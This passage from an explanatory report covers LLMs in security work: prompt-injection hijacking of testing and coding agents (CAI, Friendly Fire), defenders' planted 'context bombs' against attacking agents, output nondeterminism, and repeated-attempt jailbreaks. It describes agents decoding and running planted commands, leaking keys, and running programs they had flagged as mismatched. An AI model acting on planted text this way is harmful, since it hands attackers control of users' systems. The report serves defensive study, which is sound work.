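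For simple file sorting, a provider could relax the guardrail on inputs and strictly limit the model's output. A scanner that can answer only "malicious", "benign" or "uncertain" can't give anyone instructions for building a weapon, even if the file contains a request for them. Investigators like those at Hugging Face need a detailed account of what an attacker did, so this wouldn't settle the dispute over their access.

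## Hijacking AI agents on both sides

An LLM that only answers questions can give a wrong verdict or none. If an LLM can also use tools, planted text can lead it to run a command, send data to an attacker or change a security setting. Researchers have taken over agents that were examining a hostile server and agents that were checking a software library for flaws. Defenders have also begun planting text for attackers' agents, and in one laboratory study this kept most of the agents from reaching anything valuable.

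### From reading to acting

Suppose a SOC's agent is investigating a suspicious website. To hijack it, an attacker needs four things to happen:

| Step | What happens | Permission the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | The agent fetches a page that contains planted text | Access to outside content |
| Adopting | The model treats the text as an instruction, or as a good reason to do something | None |
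| Calling a tool | The model asks to run a command | A tool that runs commands, and approval from a person or a program |
| Taking effect | The command opens a connection, copies a file or changes a setting | Network access, or an account with rights to the file or setting |

Developers can't use permissions to block the second step, because it happens inside the model, which reads instructions and data as one text. They can only make it less likely. They can remove permissions at the other steps, but the agent may need them for its work, for example to fetch the page when it investigates a site.

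*The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) reports that direct prompt injection succeeded against 17 of the 18 models (94.4%) tested as agents. Attacks like these could make popular models install and run malware. The percentage is the share of models that were vulnerable, so it doesn't show how often any one model would comply.

One command can start a longer attack. The paper *The Promptware Kill Chain* (January 2026) uses "promptware" for prompts that behave like malware, and divides such an attack into seven steps. Prompt injection gives the attacker initial access, and a jailbreak then removes the model's restrictions. The hijacked agent explores what it can reach. The attacker's text is saved in the agent's memory, or in documents the agent will retrieve later, so that it survives the end of the session. The agent can then take new orders from the attacker, spread the text to other systems or users,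 and finally carry out the attacker's goal, such as stealing data.

The paper presents these steps as a way of thinking about attacks and notes that some attacks won't fit them. The steps give defenders more places to look. For example, if a SOC deletes a hostile log entry but doesn't clear the agent's memory, the agent may still be following the attacker's instructions the next day.

### A hostile server and the agent testing it

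Penetration testers attack systems with the owner's permission to find flaws, and some now have agents do much of the work. These agents need to run commands and constantly read replies from servers that may be hostile. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025) tested what a hostile server could do to CAI, a framework for security-testing agents made by Mayoral-Vilches's company, Alias Robotics.

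The agent first requested the server's headers, the technical details that precede a web page, and received an ordinary reply. It then fetched the page, which contained a note styled as a system message, with a vulnerability warning and an encoded command. The agent reported that it had found a flaw, then decoded the command and prepared to run it. The command would have given the attacker control of the tester's computer, but the researchers intercepted it. All this took less than 20 seconds. In another test, the agent sent a list of its own settings, including an access key, to the server.

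The agent's task was to find and exploit flaws, so planted text that described a flaw and gave a command looked like progress. CAI had marked the server's reply as data. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning think the markers made the model trust the text more, but they report no runs without markers for comparison.

They wrote 14 versions of the attack and tried each one ten times against agents without the new defences:

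128 ÷ 140 = 91.4%

The rate ranged from 20 out of 20 for plain commands to 7 out of 10 for commands hidden in comments or documentation. The paper also gives a success rate of 100%, which means every version worked at least once. The 7 out of 10 came from a single version, so the same attack sometimes took over the agent and sometimes failed.

The researchers then built four layers of defence. The first runs the agent's commands inside a container, an isolated environment that the tester can throw away afterwards. The second filters web replies for signs of planted commands before the model reads them. The third stops the agent from writing scripts that decode and run hidden code. The fourth checks the agent's inputs with fixed patterns and a second AI, and blocks outgoing commands that would leak the agent's settings.

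With these defences, none of the 140 attempts succeeded, and the checks added about 12 milliseconds. But the researchers built the defences to stop 14 versions of the attack and then tested them on the same 14. One filter looks for wording used in those attacks, which an attacker who knew about the filter could change. The paper claims a false-alarm rate below 0.1% without describing a test on harmless pages. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning themselves call the protection fragile, because each new ability an LLM gains may open a way around it. A flaw in the container software could also let an attacker out, and the container doesn't protect keys stored inside it.

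### Friendly Fire

The hostile server sent CAI's agent an explicit command, but in July 2026, researchers at the AI Now Institute hijacked commercial agents with text that looked like ordinary advice to programmers. The institute's *Exploit Brief* describes the attack, called Friendly Fire. The Hacker News (2026) names the researchers as Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf.

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Code with three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8) and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Both products are programming agents that their makers also promote for finding security flaws. The researchers ran each in a mode where an AI classifier approves commands that seem safe, so the user doesn't have to confirm every command.

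The researchers took a copy of geopy, a library for looking up geographic coordinates, and added a few files. The documentation now recommended running a script as a security check. The script referred to well-known checking tools but also started a malicious program. Because Claude Code often inspects a program before running it, the researchers included harmless source code that appeared to belong to the malicious program.

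When a user asked for a security test of the library, the agent read the documentation, examined the script and the program, judged them safe and ran them without asking. The approval step failed because it relied on AI to recognise a disguise designed to fool AI. An openly hostile instruction might have been less effective. In May 2026, the maintainer of a testing tool called jqwik added an instruction telling AI agents to delete tests and code. Claude Code detected it and stopped, but some other agents did not.

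Milanov and Khlaaf designed the attack for Sonnet 4.6, but it worked unchanged on the other three models. In some runs, Sonnet 5 detected that the added files weren't part of the official library, and Opus 4.8 detected that the program didn't match its supposed source code, but both ran the program anyway. Better detection by the model would therefore not be enough unless the software around it also stopped the run when such a mismatch appeared.

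The researchers say they repeated the attack successfully many times, but they don't report how many attempts they made or how many failed, so there is no success rate to compare with the 91.4% for CAI. They warn that results may vary because the models are non-deterministic and the vendors can change them. The test ended once the malicious program ran and didn't include a sandbox escape. The researchers argue that a sandbox might not contain the program, and they cite two flaws found in Claude Code's own sandbox in 2026, which make an escape plausible.

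According to the AI Now Institute, neither vendor's disclosure policy covers this kind of attack. The researchers told both companies about it anyway and offered to help them reproduce it, but say they received no reply. Neither company had responded to questions when ITPro published *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against you*.

AI Now Institute recommends keeping AI agents away from untrusted data if they can run code or reach critical systems. It doesn't consider human approval a good substitute, because people who see many requests stop examining them closely. Following this advice strictly would rule out much of the work companies buy security agents to do. Eljan Mahammadli of the company Polygraf AI told ITPro that the attack shouldn't rule out AI for defence. Much of this disagreement depends on how well a company can isolate the agent, which the experiment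 didn't measure.

### Turning guardrails against an intruder's agent

An intruder's agent also has to read whatever it finds, and defenders can decide what that is. They have long planted canaries, such as fake passwords and files, that raise an alert when someone touches them. Tracebit, a company that sells canaries, ran 951 attacks by ten AI models in a copy of a company's cloud account. In 95.9% of the runs, a canary warned the defender before the attack succeeded. The median warning came eight minutes before the agent's first critical action. That may be too little time for a person to respond, so researchers have looked for ways to slow or stop the agent. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) had already proposed defences that exploit the weaknesses of attackers' LLMs.

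Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (July 2026) borrows the trick of putting forbidden text in malware. The researchers planted a short text on a sensitive subject in a fake stored password, so that reading it would trigger an agent's guardrails. They tested five models in 152 runs. The agent gained full administrator access in 57% of runs without the text and 5% of runs with it.

The most effective subject for the text depended on the model. Text about dangerous biology stopped Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while text about topics that are politically sensitive in China worked better on Chinese models run by Chinese providers. The baseline account had no decoys, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the text from the effect of the fake password.

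Tracebit's *Context Bombs Against Abliterated AI Models* reports that the July texts failed against Qwen3.8-27B, a downloadable model, and against a modified version that refuses fewer requests. The researchers then used prompt injection, planting an instruction to halt, which stopped both versions in initial tests. This method works without a guardrail, as long as the model follows an instruction it finds in someone else's files.

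### Nine traps in a cloud account

In October 2026, Tracebit broadened the term "context bomb" to cover any planted material that changes what an attacking agent does. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) reports 773 runs with seven models. Each agent received a low-level account in a simulated company on Amazon's cloud service and had two hours to gain more privileges, run code or reach protected data. The researchers added nine traps to a baseline that contained ordinary canaries, first one at a time and then together.

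One trap was a fake penetration-test report that listed vulnerable systems and described them as canaries. Another gave the agent encrypted files to crack, and others made it wait for a slow service or read through an apparently endless series of pages. These are the results with all nine traps in place:

| Measure | Ordinary canaries | With all nine traps |
|---|---|---|
| Average objectives completed per run | 2.48 | 0.23 |
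| Runs that completed at least one | 70 of 71 | 13 of 70 |
| Runs that completed one within five minutes | 41 of 71 | 0 of 70 |
| Model cost per completed objective | $1.33 | $31.10 |

Townsend (2026), in *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets*, describes this as cutting attack success by up to 91%. The figure is the fall in the average number of objectives:

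(2.48 − 0.23) ÷ 2.48 = 91%

If success means completing at least one objective, the rate fell from 98.6% to 18.6%, a relative reduction of 81%. This second measure is more relevant to a company whose most sensitive data an attacker could reach by completing a single objective.

The 23-fold rise in cost per completed objective covers only six of the models, because two runs with the seventh had incomplete records. This measure includes money spent on runs that achieved nothing, so it rises when agents fail more often, even if each run costs the same. Average spending per run rose by a factor of only 1.6 to 3.9, depending on the model, so most of the 23-fold increase came from the fall in completed objectives.

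Individual models differed widely from the average. GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek completed at least one objective in 39 of 40 baseline runs, but none in 40 runs with all the traps. With the fake report alone, they completed at least one in 2 of 40 runs, as some agents believed the report and left vulnerable systems untouched. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached an objective in 8 of 10 runs with every trap, but it took 81 minutes per run instead of 9, and its average spending rose from $5.55 to $21.77.

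Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs* acknowledges that Astra also reached objectives sooner when it had the fake report. The report named systems that really were vulnerable, so an agent that doubted the warnings may have used it as a list of targets. Other traps delayed attacks without preventing them. The encrypted files raised GLM 5.3's average time to its first objective from 4.0 to 31.2 minutes, but the model succeeded in all ten runs either way.

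### Agents that know about the traps

Attackers can read about these traps as easily as defenders. Tracebit's July agents had no warning about the planted text. The October runs tested the baseline, each trap alone and the traps combined, but didn't compare warned agents with unwarned ones. The results therefore don't show whether an attacker could defeat the traps by adding a sentence about them to the agent's instructions.

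An agent can see through a trap without a warning, as GLM did when it recognised that one series of pages was effectively endless. Tracebit has found more capable models harder to deceive, and it expects its research to end up in models' training data. But it argues that an effective attacker has to be curious and follow promising leads, so training a model to ignore every trap would make it worse at hacking. That is plausible for the decoy tasks, but an agent could still learn to test a report's claims before believing them.

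In November, Tracebit tried all nine traps against AntiFox, a modified version of the Artex attack framework. The company's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports that agents reached an objective in 58 of 60 runs without traps or canaries, and in 11 of 59 with them. Agents touched a canary in every run with traps, and for five of the six models the median time to the first touch was under five minutes.

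The overall rate was close to October's, but individual models' results changed a lot. Astra succeeded in none of its 10 runs with traps, down from 8 of 10 the month before, while GLM rose from 2 of 10 to 5 of 9. The framework around the model probably explains part of this, but chance also matters with so few runs. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would fail all 10 runs in about 35% of such tests.

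All these results come from a company that sells the defence and built the test environment. The October figures leave out runs that ended in refusals, provider blocks or technical failures, so they measure deception rather than guardrails. Tracebit also reports that, while it was building its test system, some agents noticed that the cloud account was fake, and some completed attacks that the scoring program failed to recognise, which would make a defence look better than it is.

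### Comparing the two sides

Hijacking a defender's agent and trapping an attacker's agent use the same weakness, but the two sides face different risks:

| | Attacker's text, defender's agent | Defender's text, attacker's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the text | The attacker writes the page, package or log entry | The defender writes the decoys and chooses where to put them |
| Who can retry | The attacker can send new versions and practise on the same product | The attacker can start again with another model, but each run may raise an alert |
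| Who can check | The defender can have a person approve commands, which slows the agent | The attacker can test whether a password or system is real |
| If the text works | The defender may lose control of a computer and its keys | The attacker loses time and money and may be exposed |
| If the text fails | The attacker loses little, unless someone notices it | The intruder may reach the real target |

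Retries favour the attacker, whether the hijacked agent belongs to the attacker or the defender. Tracebit notes that some attackers have plenty of time and money and can run many attempts in parallel. Even after a 23-fold increase, $31.10 is a small price for a company's customer records. Traps are much more useful if they stop the attack or give the defender time to remove the intruder.

Checking can also weaken a decoy. Gans (2026), in *Calibrated Bait*, analyses this with a mathematical model of an intruder who finds a password that may be fake. To take a simple case, let p be the chance that the password is a decoy, G the intruder's gain from a real one and L the loss from using a decoy. Using it without checking pays, on average, if:

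(1 − p) × G > p × L

A perfect check lets the intruder use only real passwords. If p is the share of passwords that are decoys, G is the gain from using a real one and L is the loss from using a decoy, the check is worth the smaller of (1 − p) × G and p × L, before subtracting its cost. Suppose G and L are both 10. If 20% of passwords are decoys, the check is worth 2, because it prevents an occasional loss. At 80% it is also worth 2, because it finds the occasional real password that the intruder would otherwise avoid. At 50%, where an intruder without the check would do equally well using a password or leaving it alone, the check is worth 5.

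A defender who mainly wants to catch intruders wants the largest share of decoys that won't scare them off, which in this example is just below 50%. Intruders also gain most from checking at that share. Gans shows that when intruders are able to check for decoys, the defender may have to use a smaller share of them, even if no intruder ever checks. If checking becomes easier, intruders may trigger fewer decoys while attacking just as many real systems, so a drop in alerts doesn't prove that a company is safer. The result is theoretical, and Gans doesn't measure how easily an AI agent can check a decoy.

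According to the model, when checks take little effort, a defender may do better by concentrating decoys where they discourage attacks. The fake report also aims to discourage attacks, by making real systems look too risky to touch. But a company's own agents may read the traps too. Tracebit suggests using texts that trigger the guardrails of models the company doesn't use. This wouldn't help with the fake report, which could lead the company's own security agent to mistake a vulnerable system for a decoy that doesn't need fixing.

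## Why the same input can get different verdicts

The same planted command sometimes took over the security-testing agent CAI and sometimes failed. LLMs can vary like this because developers usually set them to choose words partly at random. Some variation remains even when developers turn this randomness off, because the scores used to choose each word can change slightly with the hardware and how busy it is.

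### Choosing words at random

An LLM gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the software then makes a weighted random draw, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains. With temperature T, the formula is:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / sum_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i and p_i is its probability. The bottom line adds up the same quantity for every token j, so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose a model reads a log entry and gives "malicious" a score of 2, "benign" a score of 1 and every other word a negligible score:

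| Temperature | "Malicious" | "Benign" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.7 | 81% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0% |

At a temperature of 1, a SOC that submitted this entry 100 times would get about 27 benign verdicts. Setting the temperature to 0 would mean dividing by zero, so the software skips the random draw and takes the token with the highest score, a method called greedy decoding.

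The model makes this random draw for every token it writes. If it writes an explanation before its verdict, chance can change the explanation, which changes the scores for "malicious" and "benign".

Some designs depend on this variation. Tsegai and colleagues ran most of their alert-sorting agents at a temperature of 0.2, but used 0.7 for one that investigates each alert three times and takes a majority vote, since the vote would be pointless if all three investigations were identical. Some models don't let users set the temperature, and *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 is one of them.

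Some software also lets developers fix the seed, a number that determines the random draws. The same seed then leads to the same choices, as long as the probabilities are the same too.

### Rounding at temperature 0

Greedy decoding would always give the same answer if the model's scores never changed. But computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. In the common 64-bit format:

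(10^16 − 10^16) + 1 = 1

10^16 + (−10^16 + 1) = 0

In the second line, the computer first has to store −9,999,999,999,999,999. The format can't represent this number, so the computer rounds it to −10^16 and the 1 disappears.

LLMs usually run in much coarser number formats. One of the most common, bf16, keeps 7 binary digits after the leading 1, compared with 23 in fp32. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In bf16, the total is about 1.008 if the two small numbers are added first, but exactly 1 if 0.0016 and 1 are added first. In fp32, both orders give the same total.

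A model's scores come from enormous numbers of such additions. GPUs, the chips that run most LLMs, split long sums into parts, work on the parts at the same time and then combine the results. How they split a sum depends partly on the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. An alert may share a batch with two other requests at night and with thirty at noon. The server may process the two batches with different routines that add the numbers in different orders and produce slightly different scores. Changing the type or number of GPUs can have the same effect.

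Rounding is not random in the way the draw is. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) repeated requests with the same hardware, precision, batch and software, and the scores were identical to the last digit in every configuration they tested. But a company that rents an LLM can't see or control which other requests share its batch, so the changes look random to the company.

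Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on four small LLMs, using greedy decoding and 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. When one reasoning model answered a set of 500 maths problems in bf16, more than 90% of its answers diverged at some point between configurations, compared with 2.2% in fp32. Most of these differences didn't affect whether the final answer was right, as the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across configurations was only about 1 percentage point in bf16. On a harder set of 30 problems, it was 9 points, or roughly three problems.

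Running a model entirely in fp32 roughly doubles the memory and time it needs, so providers have good reason to use less precise formats. Other software can make inference repeatable with less overhead.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) examined the probabilities that models assign to words. They ran questions through several models on four types of chip, alongside other requests, 50 times in each configuration. Probabilities between about 10% and 90% varied noticeably from run to run, while those near 0% or 100% hardly changed.

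The underlying scores varied by similar amounts in both cases, but softmax reduces the effect of a change when one option is far ahead. If a model has two options and the gap between their scores grows by 0.1, a probability of 50% rises to 52.5%, but a probability of 99.33% rises only to 99.39%. For most tokens, one option is far ahead, such as when the model is finishing a word it has already begun, but a longer answer is more likely to include a token for which the top options are close.

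Fu and colleagues found that probabilities varied more in larger batches, but Yuan and colleagues found that they varied more in smaller ones. Yuan and colleagues split each model across two or four GPUs, while Fu and colleagues used one, which may explain the difference. A defender therefore can't assume that small batches are safer.

### When a label can flip

Small changes in scores matter only if they change which option comes first. Let d be the most that any score moves. In the worst case, the leading score falls by d and the runner-up rises by d, so:

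new gap ≥ old gap − 2d

The label can therefore flip only if the original gap is at most 2d. In the log example the gap is 1, so at least one score must move by 0.5 or more. Kasa and colleagues found that changing the batch size in fp32 moved probabilities by less than 0.00001, which could flip a label only if the two were almost exactly tied. But switching one type of classifier from fp32 to bf16 moved a score by up to 0.56. If both scores in the example moved that far in opposite directions, "malicious" would fall to 1.44 and "benign" would rise to 1.56.

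Yuan and colleagues report a case in which two answers to the same question diverged because the two most probable words swapped order. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding picked "have" instead.

The condition identifies labels that a change of a given size can't flip, but it doesn't identify which of the others will flip, because their scores may move by less than d or in the same direction. Kasa and colleagues checked a version that uses probabilities. All 375 label changes caused by different batch sizes in bf16 met the condition, and 56.5% of the predictions that met it changed label. Labels changed for 30.6% of predictions whose top two probabilities were less than 1 percentage point apart, compared with 0.18% of those at least 25 points apart.

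*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found the same pattern in Jev, a hosted model that judged whether answers met marking criteria. Over five passes through one set of answers, about 3% of its verdicts changed at least once. For every verdict that changed, the average probability that the answer met the criterion was within 10 percentage points of 50%. Jev reported the same version number throughout, so a model update is unlikely to explain the changes.

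Labels can also change more often when a model has more of them to choose from, because the probability is spread more thinly and the two most likely labels are often closer together. In Kasa and colleagues' tests, changing the batch size in bf16 changed 3.1% of labels on a two-class task and 6.2% to 7.8% on a five-class task. This may help explain why repeated runs in *MARS* usually agreed more often on whether to raise an alert than on which of four classes to assign.

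### Stable labels and moving scores

A label can stay the same even when the score behind it changes a lot. In an October 2026 study, Kasa and colleagues trained 180 small text classifiers on texts such as film reviews and news stories, and kept the 158 that did clearly better than guessing. None was a security system, but companies can build email filters in much the same way.

Changing only the batch size flipped no labels in 226,104 comparisons in fp32. In bf16, it shifted one prediction's probabilities by 56.7 percentage points without changing the label, which can happen when there are several classes. For example, if a detector's probability that a file is ransomware falls from 95% to 38.3%, ransomware may still be the most likely class. But a company that automatically blocks files above 90% would no longer block this one.

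When Kasa and colleagues altered the precision or the padding, decisions based on such thresholds changed more often than labels did. A security operations centre that logs only the labels would miss some of these changes.

Padding was the largest factor in the study. Software often adds blank tokens to the shorter texts in a batch so that all the texts are the same length. GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, learns a separate adjustment for each position in a text. If the software puts 20 blanks to the left of an email, the first real word is in position 21, and with 50 blanks it is in position 51. The model therefore receives different inputs for the same email.

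Changing the amount of padding flipped 20.1% of labels in classifiers based on GPT-2, which had padding on the left, but none in classifiers with padding on the right, where the real words keep their positions. The researchers then trained GPT-2 classifiers that counted only real words when numbering positions. None of their labels changed in 25,986 comparisons. Going back to the old numbering changed 5,769, which confirms that the numbering caused the flips.

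Padding can flip even confident labels because it can move scores much further than rounding does. But many newer LLMs, including Qwen3, encode positions by the distance between words. Qwen3 kept all its labels in the same test, even with padding on the left, so the problem mainly affects older designs.

A verdict can also depend on the other texts in the batch. Some systems save memory by rounding numbers to 8-bit integers, using a scale calculated from the whole batch. Changing the other texts therefore changes the rounding for the text being classified. In batches of 256, this flipped 14 of 384 labels from GPT-2 classifiers. The other texts had no effect when the scale was fixed in advance.

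Moving a tested classifier to cheaper hardware may cause a larger change. Kasa and colleagues moved classifiers from GPUs using fp32 to ordinary processors using 8-bit integers. Classifiers based on BERT, an older Google model, changed about 0.3% of their labels. One type of GPT-2 classifier changed 5.6% on average and 39% in the worst case. Accuracy measured before such a move may therefore not apply afterwards.

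### How one different word redirects an agent

A classifier gives a single answer, but an LLM that writes text bases each new word on the ones it has already written. Kasa and colleagues gave GPT-2 three prompts at temperature 0, first on their own and then in a batch of 32. In bf16, the two outputs for each prompt diverged after 4 to 14 steps, and 91 to 119 of the 128 tokens differed. In fp32, the two outputs were identical.

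Two outputs can differ in wording and still give the same verdict. In an agent, however, the word that differs may be a search term or a tool name, which leads the agent to different evidence. The agent might search for a username in one run and find nothing, but search for a network address in another and find the intrusion. Tsegai and colleagues' tests showed that an agent is much more likely to dismiss an attack when its searches find nothing.

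When one model call passes its work to the next, a small omission can also lead to a wrong verdict. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) describes a system in which one call chooses the searches, another summarises the results, and a third gives the verdict from the summary alone. If the summary mentions a series of failed logins in one run but omits them in the next, the final call cannot recover them.

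*Agentic Security* (2026) gives a formula for how quickly the runs of an agent can part. Let κ be the highest chance that any single decision comes out the same way twice, and L the number of decisions. Then:

chance that two runs make all the same decisions ≤ κ^L

If κ is 99%, two runs have at most an 82% chance of following the same path through 20 decisions, and at most a 37% chance through 100. The paper applies this to complaints from two customers of an AI penetration-testing tool, who rescanned unchanged code with the same model version and got different numbers of findings. Different paths can still lead to nearly the same report, so the formula doesn't give the chance that the findings will differ.

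An agent's design also affects which evidence it finds. Tsegai and colleagues gave 225 attack alerts to five agents built on the same model with access to the same logs. All five caught 32 of the alerts, all five missed 26, and they disagreed on the other 167. The designs probably account for much of this disagreement, but some of it could be chance because none of the agents ran at temperature 0. Each agent saw each alert only once, so the results can't show how much.

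### Repeated runs on security tasks

In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, 5.5% of the 200 package classifications changed between three identical runs at temperature 0 and 9% changed between prompt wordings. Seven packages were in both groups. If the two kinds of change were unrelated, the expected overlap would be about one:

200 × 5.5% × 9% ≈ 1

This suggests that some packages were borderline cases whose classification almost any disturbance could change, as expected from the label-flip condition. Of the 200 packages, 22 (11%) had an unstable classification. By the paper's estimate, even if every unstable classification flipped, the share of packages classified as vulnerable would move by only about 1.4 percentage points from 26.1%. A researcher counting vulnerable packages could accept that shift, but a programmer deciding whether to install one of the 22 would have less reason to trust the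 verdict.

Larger changes appeared when models searched whole programs for flaws. Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, gave six models the code of four WordPress plugins, add-ons for a common website system. Each plugin had one known vulnerability. The researchers used five prompts and ran every combination three times, so each model had 20 combinations of plugin and prompt:

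| Model | Known flaws found in each round | Same result in all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50%, 50%, 45% | 95% |
| Codex GPT-5.4 | 45%, 50%, 45% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55%, 70%, 65% | 75% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 50%, 35%, 60% | 75% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 35%, 35%, 35% | 50% |
| Qwen 3 Coder Next | 35%, 30%, 45% | 50% |

As the middle column shows, Qwen 3.5 found the flaw in seven of the 20 combinations in every round, but not always in the same seven. In half of the combinations, it found the flaw in some rounds and missed it in others. Gemini was the most consistent, partly because it missed many of the same flaws every time. Claude found more overall but was less predictable. The 20 combinations involve only four vulnerabilities, one of which no model ever found, so these percentages could be quite different with other plugins.

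*The History Is the Detector* (2026) reports ten identical scans of Pillow, a Python library for working with images. Every scan began with the same 30,594 possible matches, and an LLM agent then judged which were bugs. On average, three scans together produced 75.8% of all the findings from the ten, and five produced 85.7%. Together, the ten scans reported four of the five vulnerabilities used as a check, but a typical scan reported only one. Some of the extra findings were probably false alarms, so these percentages may not match the share of real bugs found.

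These studies mostly ran models at their default settings. The changes in results therefore come from an unknown mix of random sampling, rounding and different choices by the agents. The rates of change also can't show which task is inherently less stable, because the studies used different models and defined a changed result differently.

### The Cisco Talos test of 66 settings

Cisco Talos tested consistency on a task closer to the work of a SOC. It gave the same logs to 66 combinations of Anthropic and OpenAI models and reasoning settings, and asked whether the logs were real or synthetic. The reasoning setting controls how much work a model does before it answers. The models could use ordinary command-line tools to examine 80,054 records from a simulated company, including network traffic, computer activity and emails. All the records were synthetic, though Talos told the models they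 might be real.

For each combination, four agents took the roles of a threat hunter, a detection engineer, a network analyst and a computer analyst. Each gave a score from 0 (real) to 100 (synthetic). The average of the four was the panel's score, and Talos ran five panels for each combination. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Reasoning setting | Median score | Lowest and highest | Cost per panel |
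|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 73.00 | 57.25–77.50 | $5.45 |
| Medium | 81.50 | 80.25–88.75 | $15.24 |
| High | 87.25 | 70.25–89.50 | $28.58 |
| XHigh | 92.75 | 92.00–95.75 | $38.55 |
| Max | 90.00 | 88.75–92.75 | $53.88 |
| Ultra | 96.25 | 95.00–98.00 | $55.48 |

The high setting had a better median than the medium one, but its worst panel scored 17 points below its median. If a SOC required a score of 75 before it called logs synthetic, the high setting would have failed in one of five panels, while the medium setting would not have failed in any. Medium also cost about half as much. Each panel score is an average of four agents, so individual agents may have varied more than the table shows. With only five panels per setting, scores in regular use may fall well below the worst one recorded here.

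More reasoning raised the cost but did not always improve the score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly lower at max than at xhigh, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna scored lower with each increase in reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 8 points from medium to high, then lost 9.5 at xhigh. Chance could explain some of these differences, since repeated panels at the same setting could differ by more. Luna's steady decline is harder to explain by chance, although Talos tested Luna on only one set of logs.

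Tsegai and colleagues also found that extra checking could make verdicts worse. One of their agents reviewed its own decisions about alerts and changed 95 of them, correcting 16 mistakes and making 79 correct decisions wrong. Another generated questions to check its decisions, which corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. That agent used more than six times as many tokens as the simplest of the five designs and had the lowest F1 score.

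The agents' roles also affected Talos's results. Across all settings, the median score was 43 for the threat hunter and 31 for the detection engineer. Within the same model, setting and round, scores typically differed by 5 points between roles. All four roles had medians below 50, so a typical agent leaned towards the wrong answer.

Some agents sometimes gave no usable answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always followed the required format at the low and medium settings, but broke it in 10 of 27 attempts at high and 15 of 29 at max. Even with retries, it completed only two of five panels at high and none at max. Claude Sonnet 5 had no refusals or safety blocks at low or medium, one at high, four at xhigh and five at max. Talos left Anthropic's Fable out of the main test because safeguards blocked 21 of 31 early attempts, even though the account was in Anthropic's programme for verified security workers.

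Talos included failed attempts in its cost and time figures, but calculated scores only from complete panels. Its final comparison also excluded any setting with fewer than three complete panels. The scores therefore don't reflect how often a model failed to answer.

The test measures consistency better than accuracy. Because all the logs were synthetic, an agent that called everything synthetic would have scored 100. Talos would have needed to include real logs to check whether the high-scoring models could tell them from synthetic ones. The task also didn't involve finding an intrusion, so a model that did well might still miss one. But the spread between panels doesn't depend on which answer was right, and it shows that the same agents can reach noticeably different conclusions from the same evidence.

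## What repeated attempts do for the attacker

If a system always gives the same answer to the same input, an attacker who fails has to change the input to succeed. If the answers vary, sending the same input again may be enough. How much the attacker gains from repeated attempts depends on whether every input has some chance of success or only a few do, and on what the attacker loses with each failure.

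### The chance of at least one success

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and no attempt affects the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The attacker succeeds at least once in every other case:

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For an attack that works 2% of the time, 50 attempts give:

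1 − 0.98^50 = 64%

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding by the 35th attempt. If a defender halves the chance per attempt to 1%, the attacker needs about twice as many attempts for the same overall chance, which may cost very little if a program sends them.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show that repeating a harmful request can be enough to make it succeed. They sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, a small, old model. When the model answered each request once, none succeeded. They then asked for 100 answers to each request at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used. An AI judge that checked whether the answers were specific and convincing found at least one success for 50% of the requests.

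A cruder check, which looked only for refusal phrases, put the figure at 100%, although some of the answers it counted were incoherent. Repeated attempts give the judge, as well as the model, more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of refusals as successes, a model that refuses a request 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one false success. One of the researchers read the answers informally and put the figure at about 42%, so the 50% is probably not far off.

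### Two systems with the same average

The formula needs a value for p, but testers usually have only an average over many cases. An attack might fool each of two systems 5% of the time on average. In system A, it has a 5% chance of working in every case. In system B, it has a 50% chance in a tenth of the cases and no chance in the rest.

| Attempts on each case | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
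| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 100 | 99% | 10% |

A test with one attempt per case can't distinguish system A from system B. In system B, ten attempts are enough to succeed on nearly all the cases where an attack can succeed, and further attempts add almost nothing. Putting the average chance of success into the formula gives the right result for system A but one that is far too high for system B. As long as each case has a fixed chance of success and the attempts are independent, any variation in that chance between cases makes the true figure lower than the formula's.

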